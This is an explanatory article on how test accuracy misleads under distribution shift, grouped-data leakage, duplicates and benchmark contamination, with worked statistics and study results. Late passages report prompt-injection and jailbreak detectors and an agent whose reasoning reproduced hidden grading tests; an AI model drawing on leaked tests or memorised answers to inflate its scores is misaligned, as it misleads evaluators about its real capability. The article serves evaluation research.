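# Why test accuracy can mislead: the i.i.d. assumption, distribution shift and out-of-distribution evaluation

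## What a test score estimates and the assumption behind it

Test accuracy is the share of held-out items that a machine-learning model gets right. Researchers use it to compare models, and companies and hospitals use it to decide whether a model is ready to deploy. They all treat it as a forecast, expecting a model that labels 92% of its test photographs correctly to do about as well on its users' photographs. This forecast relies on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, which is that the training items, test items and future cases are all independent draws from the same distribution. When the assumption fails, accuracy in use can be far below the test score, or occasionally above it, and the score alone doesn't reveal the gap. Any difference between the distribution behind a model's training or test data and the one it encounters in use is called distribution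 shift.

### Training sets, test sets and distributions

Most of the systems discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "spam". Developers build one from examples, each pairing an input x with its correct label y, which they split into a training set and a test set. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier to fit the training set. The developers don't use the test set until the classifier is finished, and then they count how many of the test examples it labels correctly. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

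Splitting data into training and test sets guards against memorisation. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to past papers, while the other looks for patterns and gets 90% of questions right. The memoriser scores 100% if the exam reuses past questions but may freeze if the questions are new, while the other student still scores 90%. Accuracy on the training set ranks the memoriser higher, which is the wrong order for judging performance on new questions.

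A distribution assigns a probability to every pair (x, y) that might come up, which covers both how likely each kind of photograph is and how likely each label is for it. It is a mathematical stand-in for the process that produces the data, and nobody can write it down for the photographs that people upload to a website. A finished model still has a definite accuracy on a distribution P, which is the probability a that the model is right about one fresh draw from P. Developers want to know a but can only estimate it. Data are in-distribution (ID) for a model if they come from the same distribution as its training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one.

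### Why the average works, and how precisely

Take a finished model and n test items. Let cᵢ be 1 if the model is right on item i and 0 if it is wrong. Test accuracy is the average

â = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n.

Each item is drawn from P, so each cᵢ equals 1 with probability a and has expected value a. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected value of â is (a + a + … + a) / n = a. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that scores over many test sets drawn the same way would centre on the true accuracy. Accuracy on the training set lacks this property because the model depends on those items.

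A single score can still differ from a. Each cᵢ has variance a(1 − a), so the standard deviation of the average is √(a(1 − a)/n). For a model with 90% accuracy and 10,000 test items, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the scores approximately follow a normal distribution when n is large, so about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of a. The 95% normal interval is therefore 90% plus or minus about 0.6 points.

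A more cautious interval comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. For n independent quantities that each lie between 0 and 1, it limits the probability that their average strays from its expected value by t or more:

P(|â − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 items, t is 0.0136, so at 95% confidence the true accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the score. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the standard guarantee for held-out data by fixing the classifier, treating its errors on the test items as i.i.d., and applying this inequality.

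| Test items | Hoeffding, 95% | Normal interval at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 13.6 points | ± 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 4.3 points | ± 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1.4 points | ± 0.6 points |
| 100,000 | ± 0.4 points | ± 0.2 points |

Hoeffding's interval is wider because it holds for every sample size and every true accuracy, including 50%, where scores vary most. The normal interval is only an approximation based on the observed accuracy, and it is unreliable when that accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 100 items out of 100 right, the formula gives a standard deviation of zero and an interval of zero width, while Hoeffding's bound still allows a true accuracy as low as 86.4%. In both columns, precision grows with the square root of n, so halving the interval takes four times as many items. *Generalization in Classification*, another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*,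 gives the number of items needed to get within one point as 10,000 by the normal approximation in its worst case and roughly 15,000 by Hoeffding. The 15,000 figure covers error in one direction only, and covering both takes about 18,400 items.

Many published tests are far smaller. HumanEval, a widely used Python programming test for language models, has 164 problems, and at 85% accuracy the normal interval is plus or minus 5.5 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) criticises developers for putting the highest score in bold without checking whether its lead is larger than the noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard are not statistically significant.

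A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, which adds another source of noise to its score. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but not the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. Miller works through a simplified case in which the questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial. In that case, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

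Miller's analysis treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, and the score as an estimate of accuracy on that population. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, and NIST found pairs of language models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Forecasting performance on new questions requires generalized accuracy, and even that applies only to questions similar to those in the test.

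These intervals measure only sampling noise. If a model scores 90% on a million daytime photographs, the interval puts its accuracy on daytime photographs within 0.06 percentage points of that score, but gives no information about its accuracy on photographs taken at night.

### What independence and identical distribution each contribute

The test items must be independent of the model, or else cᵢ no longer has expected value a. Developers can break this independence without training on any test item, by using the test set to choose among models. Suppose a team tests 20 models on the same 10,000 items, each model has a true accuracy of 90%, and the models make mistakes independently of one another. The best score will be about 90.6% on average, and the team will report a gain that does not exist. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says the "hope" in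 all such procedures is that the test set still works like a fresh sample.

The test items must also be independent of one another for the confidence interval to be accurate. If they are not, the average is still unbiased, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are related. But the interval comes out too narrow. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of them. Miller computed the standard error on DROP for a real model both ways. The usual formula gave 0.44 points, and a formula that allows for the grouping gave 1.34, about three times as much.

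The interval doesn't require the test examples to be identically distributed. Hoeffding's inequality, as stated in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, requires only that the quantities be independent and bounded. Suppose a test set has 5,000 X-rays from hospital A, where the model is right 95% of the time, and 5,000 from hospital B, where it is right 85% of the time. The score will still be within 1.4 points of 90% in at least 95% of such test sets. But 90% is the accuracy on an even mixture of the two hospitals, and doctors at hospital B will see 85%.

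Independence determines how close the score is to the accuracy on some distribution, and identical distribution makes that the distribution of future cases. Independence is easier to check, because a developer can look for duplicates and grouped questions in the existing data. Checking whether next year's cases will come from the same distribution requires data that nobody has collected yet.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

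The joint distribution p(x, y) splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) and p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x | y).

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input, p(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input, p(y) is the frequency of each class, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within a class. Each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one of these factors and leaves the factor it is multiplied by unchanged.

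Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, also from *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model was trained only on photographs. Another example is a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, none of which would have helped with real patients.

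Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays fixed. The classes become more or less common, but each class looks the same as before. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that this assumption suits cases where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose 80% of patients with influenza have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. In summer, when 5% of a clinic's patients have influenza, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. In winter, when 30% have it, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. The symptoms of influenza are the same in both seasons, but a model that learned in summer to answer "not influenza" for fever is right for about 70% of feverish patients in summer and about 23% in winter.

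In concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, where the right name for the same drink depends on where in the United States the speaker lives. Diagnostic criteria and job titles also change this way over time.

A covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the model's accuracy on any particular kind of input. If the model is right on 96% of daytime photographs and 80% of night-time ones, and the share of daytime photographs falls from 70% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 91.2% to 88.0%. A developer who knows the new shares can compute this in advance. A label shift leaves the accuracy within each class unchanged. A concept shift preserves neither kind of accuracy, because the old labels are no longer correct.

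Real changes are rarely pure covariate shift or pure label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies the case where the frequency of each pair (x, y) changes by a factor that depends on x times a factor that depends on y, and proves that any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form. Without such structure, a drop in accuracy can be impossible to detect from unlabelled data. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped and the photographs stayed the same, a classifier that told cats from dogs with 92% accuracy would drop to 8%, but the unlabelled photographs would look no different. A guarantee outside the training distribution therefore needs some assumption about how the training and test distributions are related.

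### The total variation bound and why it is too loose

The classical assumption is that the two distributions are close. The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no cases in common. The bound follows in one step. The cases that a model gets right form an event; its accuracy on P is the probability of that event under P, and likewise for Q. Hence

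|accuracy on P − accuracy on Q| ≤ TV(P, Q).

Suppose a model has 92% test accuracy, and in use 90% of cases come from the test distribution while the other 10% are of a kind that the test set never contained. The total variation distance is 0.10, so by the bound, accuracy in use is between 82% and 100%. The 90/10 split gives a tighter range. Accuracy in use is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × q, where q is the unknown accuracy on the new kind, so it is between 82.8% (if q is 0) and 92.8% (if q is 100%).

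That range is ten points wide, and testing on more items from the same distribution will not narrow it. The sampling interval for 92% on 10,000 items is already only about half a point either way. The range also doesn't help in choosing between two models. A second model with 90% test accuracy has a range of 81% to 91%, which overlaps the first almost entirely, so it could easily be the better one in use. If new cases make up 30% of the total instead of 10%, the first model's range runs from 64.4% to 94.4%.

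The bound is loose mostly because it covers the worst possible case. In the example of day and night photographs, the total variation distance is 0.20, so the bound allows accuracy to fall by 20 points, but it actually fell by 3.2. To lose all 20, the model would have to be right on every daytime photograph and wrong on every night-time one. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it allows a model's errors to form any set, when the models in question may only be able to err in certain patterns.

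The distance is also unknown in practice. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a distance that counts only the differences a given class of models can detect. One can estimate this new distance without labels y by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones; if the classifier does badly, the two sets are close by this measure. Their bound on the error in use is the sum of four terms: the error on the old distribution, half the new distance, an allowance for estimating that distance from samples, and λ, the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves on both distributions.

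This is a real improvement in theory but has little practical use. λ depends on the correct labels for the new data, which are missing. For a linear model with 999 input features and 100,000 unlabelled items from each distribution, the allowance for sampling is about 1.98 at 95% confidence, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 7.5 billion items from each distribution.

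Work on better bounds continues. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) traces part of the problem to inputs that occur under only one of the two distributions, where p(y | x) cannot be compared between them. It uses optimal transport to pair old inputs with new ones so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible, then compares the labels within each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) builds on this pairing to define measures that can be estimated from data. But comparing labels requires labels from both distributions, and a developer who has a good sample of labelled cases from the new distribution can simply measure accuracy on it.

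Experiments confirm that OOD accuracy can vary widely. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six image networks to label faces as male or female. In one set-up, the training faces all had black or blond hair and the OOD test faces had brown or grey hair. The two distributions share no images, so their total variation distance is 1 and the bound permits any accuracy from 0 to 100%. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% in-distribution to 87.8%. In another set-up, hair colour was correlated with gender in the training data, and the OOD test changed the pairing. Average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The in-distribution scores were nearly the same in both set-ups, and the set-up with the higher score had the larger drop.

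Across large collections of models, the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy is often much more regular than bounds of this type would suggest. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that OOD accuracy was close to a linear function of ID accuracy on many pairs of datasets. This is an empirical finding about particular shifts, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold for others.

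## Test items tied to the training data: repeated groups, duplicates and leaked questions

Leakage is any route by which information about the test items reaches a model during training or selection. Choosing the best of many models on one test set is a mild form. More serious leakage often starts with a random split, in which software shuffles all the records and sets aside about a fifth for testing. This works if each record is a separate draw from the distribution. But records often come in groups, such as dozens of scans of one patient, thousands of frames from one camera, several essays by one writer, or all the prompts in one source dataset. If every group has ten records and a fifth of all records go to the test set, the chance that a test record has no groupmate in the training set is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. Nearly every test item then closely resembles something in the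 training data, and a model can score well by recognising the resemblance.

### How a random split rewards recognising the group

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which a model has to diagnose Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with the disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records. If the 40 records are split at random, the training set contains every person's speed with the right diagnosis, so the model can score 100% by matching speeds. If the test set holds only people absent from the training set, the model cannot tell which group the slow healthy walker or the fast patient belongs to, and accuracy is about 50%.

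The same thing happens with real data. Saeb and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell whether people were sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or going up or down stairs, using 10,299 records from phones carried by 30 people. The error rate was about 2% when they split the records at random, whether the data came from two people or thirty. When they split the data by person, it was 27% for two people and 9% for thirty, and it levelled off near 7% when the training data covered almost everyone.

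To find out which estimate was closer to the true error, they simulated patients and healthy people from a known formula and tested each trained model on ten more simulated people. Splitting by person gave an estimate close to the error on these new people, while splitting at random gave one that was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

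A model can recover a diagnosis from a person's identity alone. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (Ugail, Wirt and Howard, 2026) used recordings of electrical brain activity from 33 patients with major depression and 30 healthy people, cut into 8,267 two-second segments. It measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case (here, a segment from a patient) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A random split of segments gave an AUC of 0.9996, and a split by person gave 0.939.

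They then trained a classifier to recognise the 63 people, without giving it any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of the person it predicted. This separated patients from healthy people perfectly. The recordings may well contain a real signal of depression, since 0.939 is high for people outside the training set. But a model that used no such signal could have produced the same near-perfect score under the random split.

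Other measured drops are larger. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a 2025 review of 44 studies, describes an experiment on one set of brain scans where accuracy was 94% when the data were split by image slice and 66% when they were split by person. Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria for credible reporting. *More slices, less truth*, on magnetic resonance images, reports that published accuracy is usually above 95% on randomly chosen images and 60% to 90% on separate patients. Those figures come from different datasets and tasks, so they are weaker evidence than the Alzheimer's comparison, where only the split changed.

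Random splits of records are common. Saeb and colleagues found them in almost half of the studies they reviewed on diagnosis using phones and wearable sensors. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of dental X-ray models, confirmed a split by patient in only four of 16 publications.

### The design effect: how many independent items a test set holds

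Even when no group appears in both the training and test sets, groups within the test set make the confidence interval too narrow if it is calculated as if the items were independent. A hundred images of one patient carry less information than one image from each of a hundred patients. The same problem arises in the reading test DROP, which has several questions per passage.

Suppose n test items come in groups of m, and let r be the correlation between the model being right on one item and being right on another item of the same group. It is 0 if the mistakes within a group are unrelated, and 1 if the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. Each cᵢ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) has variance a(1 − a), where a is the true accuracy. It also has covariance r·a(1 − a) with each of the m − 1 other items in its group, and none with the rest. Adding these up over all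 n items and dividing by n² gives

variance of the score = (a(1 − a) / n) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is called the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For example, a test set with 100 images from each of 100 patients and r = 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so its 10,000 images give an effective sample size of about 326. At 90% accuracy, the 95% normal interval is plus or minus 3.3 points, compared with 0.6 if the images were independent. Narrowing it much further would take more patients, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of patients divided by r, which is 333 here, however many images each patient has.

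| 10,000 images from | r | Effective items | Interval at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | 0.1 | 917 | ± 1.9 points |
| 100 patients | 0.3 | 326 | ± 3.3 points |
| 100 patients | 0.6 | 166 | ± 4.6 points |
| 1,000 patients | 0.1 | 5,263 | ± 0.8 points |
| 1,000 patients | 0.3 | 2,703 | ± 1.1 points |
| 1,000 patients | 0.6 | 1,563 | ± 1.5 points |

The correlation r describes the model's mistakes, so it differs between models and has to be estimated from results. Real groups also rarely have equal sizes. Both problems are usually handled by resampling whole groups. For a test set of 100 patients, this means drawing 100 patients with replacement, recomputing the accuracy, repeating this a few thousand times, and taking the spread of the results as the interval. The two standard errors Miller gives for DROP imply a design effect of about 9.

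*MalariaNet* reports that the 27,558 blood cells in a widely used set of malaria images come from only about 200 patient slides, and that researchers normally split them at random by cell. That is about 138 cells per slide, so even if r were only 0.1, the whole collection would be equivalent to about 1,900 independent cells. *PathoSafe* points out that this clustering also invalidates statistical guarantees about a detector's error rate, because they assume independent cells.

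Resampling by group corrects the width of the interval but not a biased score. In the depression study, the standard deviation of the AUC over repeated random splits was 0.0004 when splitting by segment and 0.045 when splitting by person, so the inflated result from splitting by segment also looked about a hundred times more precise.

### Duplicates between training and test sets

A test set can also contain near-copies of training images when no shared patient or camera links them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which computer-vision researchers have used for years to compare models, each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all tiny photographs. Their makers drew both from a larger collection gathered automatically from web searches, in which the same photograph could appear several times with different cropping or colours.

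Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for duplicated test images. They trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, most similar first, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row that were clearly different. In CIFAR-100, 891 test images had a duplicate in the training set, and another 104 duplicated other test images, about 10% in all. In CIFAR-10 the counts were 286 and 39, or 3.25% in all. Most duplicates were the same photograph with different processing, which a check for identical pixels would miss.

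ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, had an error rate of 2.9% on the CIFAR-100 test images with a duplicate in the training set, compared with 26.1% on the full test set. On the CIFAR-10 duplicates it made no errors at all. If a share q of test items are duplicates, the score exceeds the accuracy on the remaining items by

q × (accuracy on duplicates − accuracy on the rest).

For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, this is 0.089 × (97.1 − 71.7), or about 2.3 points.

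Barz and Denzler replaced every duplicate with a new image from the same source and retested six networks. The error rate rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 it rose by 3.2 points, more than the 2.3 that the duplicates account for. Its error rate must have been around 38% on the replacement images, compared with about 28% on the others. Either the replacements were harder, or the search missed duplicates among the images left in place. Barz and Denzler note that another team had estimated the share of duplicates in CIFAR-10 at 8%.

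The ranking of the six networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two with nearly equal scores swapped places. Leakage inflates scores without changing the ranking when it helps every model about equally. All six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set, though, and Barz and Denzler suspect that earlier comparisons put smaller models at a disadvantage, because these generalise as well but memorise less.

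*Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the test images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, because they were near-copies of training images. The accuracy of four simple classifiers then fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers had checked their own field for such errors. Every review found leakage, and together they covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. One review in satellite imaging found dependence between training and test sets in all 17 papers it examined, and one in law found problems in 156 of 171.

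These counts don't give the share of all machine-learning papers with leakage. Reviewers tend to look where they expect trouble, which raises the rates, but most read only the papers and not the code, which lowers them. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound.

They sort the errors into eight types. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, leaving duplicates in the data, processing the full dataset before splitting it, and using the full dataset to choose the input variables. For example, a researcher may fill in missing values using averages over all the records, so the training records contain information from the test records. A fifth type is an input that reveals the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure from variables that included whether the patient took drugs for it. The other three are training on data from after the test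 period, dependence between training and test records, and a test set that does not represent the population the claim is about. Most authors would call the last one distribution shift, because no information about the test items reaches the model.

Leakage can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran the analyses in four papers on predicting civil wars that had all reported that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Three of the papers had errors in how they filled in missing values, and the fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. After these errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Model rankings on CIFAR held up when its duplicates were removed, but in these papers the leakage had favoured the complex models.

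### When whole datasets are the groups

Researchers often build a large dataset by pooling smaller ones. A random split then puts items from each source in both the training and test sets, and the model can learn what each source looks like.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers that screen the text sent to a language model for malicious prompts. These include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or web pages that an AI agent will read). Fomin pooled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. On official test sets from six of the sources, the AUC was 0.997, meaning that the classifier put about 3 in every 1,000 pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt in the wrong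 order. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training on all the others and testing on the one left out. The pooled AUC was 0.912, or about 88 wrongly ordered pairs in every 1,000.

For the stricter test, Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the source is often enough to get the answer. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 86% to 97% accuracy, depending on which internal features it used. But some datasets that mix both kinds of prompt also showed large drops. On one that is half malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5% on its official test set to 69.1% when Fomin kept the whole dataset out of training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

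It is less certain how much of the drop comes from recognising sources. Fomin deleted 14 features that appeared to depend on particular datasets, but the AUC barely changed, so he does not claim that those features cause the gap. Some held-out datasets may simply contain kinds of attack that the others lack. The pooled AUC also compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so if their scales differ, it falls even when each classifier ranks its own dataset well.

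Detectors of AI-written text show a similar drop for a different reason. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard language classifier on MAGE, a collection of human and machine texts from ten domains such as news, restaurant reviews and online debates. Every domain contains both kinds of text, so the domain doesn't reveal the label. The AUC was 0.982 with all domains in the training data and averaged 0.934 when they held out each domain in turn.

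The loss is more serious than it looks, because a detector in use needs a fixed threshold and few false accusations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught 80% of machine texts in the ordinary test and 59% on average in held-out domains. Even the 59% is optimistic, because setting that threshold requires labelled texts from the new domain. Among 5,000 human texts from held-out domains, the detector gave 3,019, or 60.4%, a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. It still ranked most machine texts above most human ones, but it gave many texts of both kinds a score close to 1. The AUC measures only the ranking.

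### Splits that imitate the use

The remedy is to make the test set differ from the training set in the same way that future cases will. The developer first decides what will be new in use, such as a new patient, a later month, another hospital or an unfamiliar kind of text, and finds the column in the data that records it. The developer then removes duplicates and assigns each whole group to either the training set or the test set. The developer computes averages, fills in missing values and selects inputs only after this split, using the training set alone. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, adds that altered copies of an image, such as rotated versions made to enlarge the training set, must stay in the same set as the original.

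| Split | What the test set holds | Use that it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by record | Other records from the same groups | Labelling the rest of a fixed collection |
| By group | People, cameras or writers absent from training | Diagnosing new patients, or reading new writers |
| By time | Records later than all the training records | Forecasting, or following known patients |
| By site | Whole hospitals or laboratories | Moving the model to a new site |
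| Leave one domain out | Each source or domain in turn | Meeting a new source of data |

The right way to group the data is not always obvious. In a dataset of peer reviews, Shen and colleagues kept all reviews of the same paper on one side of the split between training and validation data, because several reviewers describe the same work. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, protein families are the equivalent group in biology. If a model must handle new patients at a later date in another hospital, the test set should differ from the training data in patients, dates and hospital.

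In leave-one-domain-out validation with k domains, the developer trains k models, each on k − 1 domains, and tests each on the remaining one. Any tuning has to use the training domains, because a domain that guides the choice of settings no longer counts as unseen. The scores measure these k models, which the developer will discard because the final model is normally trained on all the domains.

A random split is right when future records will come from the groups already in the training data, in the same proportions. For example, an archive that labels a random 5% of its letters and wants a model to label the rest should split the labeled letters at random, because the remaining letters have the same writers. If each person contributes only one record, splitting by record is the same as splitting by person.

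Saeb and colleagues' advice to split by person was disputed when it appeared, and *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) sets out the disagreement. Max Little argues that records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from one mixture of people. A random split then satisfies the i.i.d. assumption, and a split by person breaks it, because the held-out person's records follow a distribution that is missing from the training set. His argument is correct for a model that will serve the same people. But a model that will diagnose new patients will also meet distributions missing from its training data, and a split by person reproduces that situation. In the same paper, Gaël Varoquaux agrees that a diagnostic method meant for new patients needs to be tested on new patients.

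Little's other objections still hold. A split by person leaves fewer people to learn from, so in a small study it can overstate the error of a final model trained on everyone. The phone data fit this, with the error falling from 27% to about 7% as more people were added to the training set. The split also doesn't remove a misleading cue that many people share. If all the healthy volunteers in a study are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease and still score well on new people from the same study. Little suggests running both kinds of split and taking a large difference as a sign that identity is affecting the predictions.

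Average scores over a few held-out domains are noisy. In Shen and colleagues' results, the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate ranged from 27% to 87% across ten domains, with a mean of 59% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If the domains are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the mean is about 47% to 71%. With three domains and the same mean and standard deviation, it would be about 16% to 100%. More texts per domain would barely narrow these intervals, because most of the variation is between domains. The domains in a benchmark are also not a random sample of any population, since its makers chose whatever was available.

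A single held-out domain can therefore reverse a comparison between models. Fomin's classifier detected 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset when it used activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, but none when it used those from the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B. Varoquaux warns against testing on one person at a time for a related reason, and recommends repeatedly holding out a random 10% to 20% of the data, which for grouped data means 10% to 20% of the groups.

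### Benchmark questions in language-model training data

Developers of a medical classifier can fix a bad split because they have both the training and test data. Benchmark creators for language models publish their questions, and copies of the questions and answers may spread across the web before a model's developers train on text from much of it. People outside the company usually cannot inspect the training text, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it included the questions.

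Earlier methods for detecting leaked questions looked for unusually high probabilities on the test text, asked the model to complete the second half of a question, or compared scores with those on newly written questions of the same kind. Signs of leakage from any of these methods can have another explanation. A model may give a high probability to a simple, predictable question it never trained on, and the second half of a question can often be guessed from the first.

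In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues used a more direct test. They examined four public base models (language models trained only to continue text) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and removed the signal that normally ends the output so that the model kept writing after its answer. They then compared the output with the other questions in the same test set, excluding any that were in the input. A question counted as leaked only if the output contained its full text, all its answer options and the reference answer, identical apart from capitalization and spacing.

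ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, including the reference solutions and a spelling mistake from one of the original questions. It also reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80.1% of GSM8K (school mathematics) and 34.6% of GPQA (graduate-level science). MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval but little of most other tests.

An exact match isn't always evidence of leakage. In WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, the questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can write one from the other. All four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of its questions, and Qin and colleagues discount these matches. Checking for exact matches can also miss leakage, because a model may have trained on a question without writing it out when tested.

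They then rescored the models, marking every leaked question wrong and keeping the total unchanged. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | Ordinary average, 20 benchmarks | Average with no credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

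ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the rule is severe because it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked question on its own. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.66 because only six of the 164 problems did not leak, and it solved all six. Dividing each model's adjusted scores by the share of questions that did not leak gives its accuracy on those questions alone. ERNIE's average by this measure is about 84, still the highest of the four. That figure is probably too high, since some of the remaining questions may also have been in the training data. The evidence of leakage is strong, but the audit does not show which of the four models is best.

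The effect of leaked questions can be clearer on a single benchmark. On GPQA, ERNIE scored 59.15%, while DeepSeek and MiMo both scored 50.89%. ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and about 50% of the others. Its whole lead came from the leaked questions, which made up about a third of the test.

Qin and colleagues also looked for leakage in agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent written instructions and grades its work with hidden tests. An automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning included grading rules missing from the instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. One task asked for a four-part chorale without specifying vocal ranges, and when prompted to list its instructions, the newer model gave all four ranges from the hidden tests. That example alone is weak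 evidence of leakage, because music textbooks print conventional ranges, but the difference between the two models is harder to explain without leakage.

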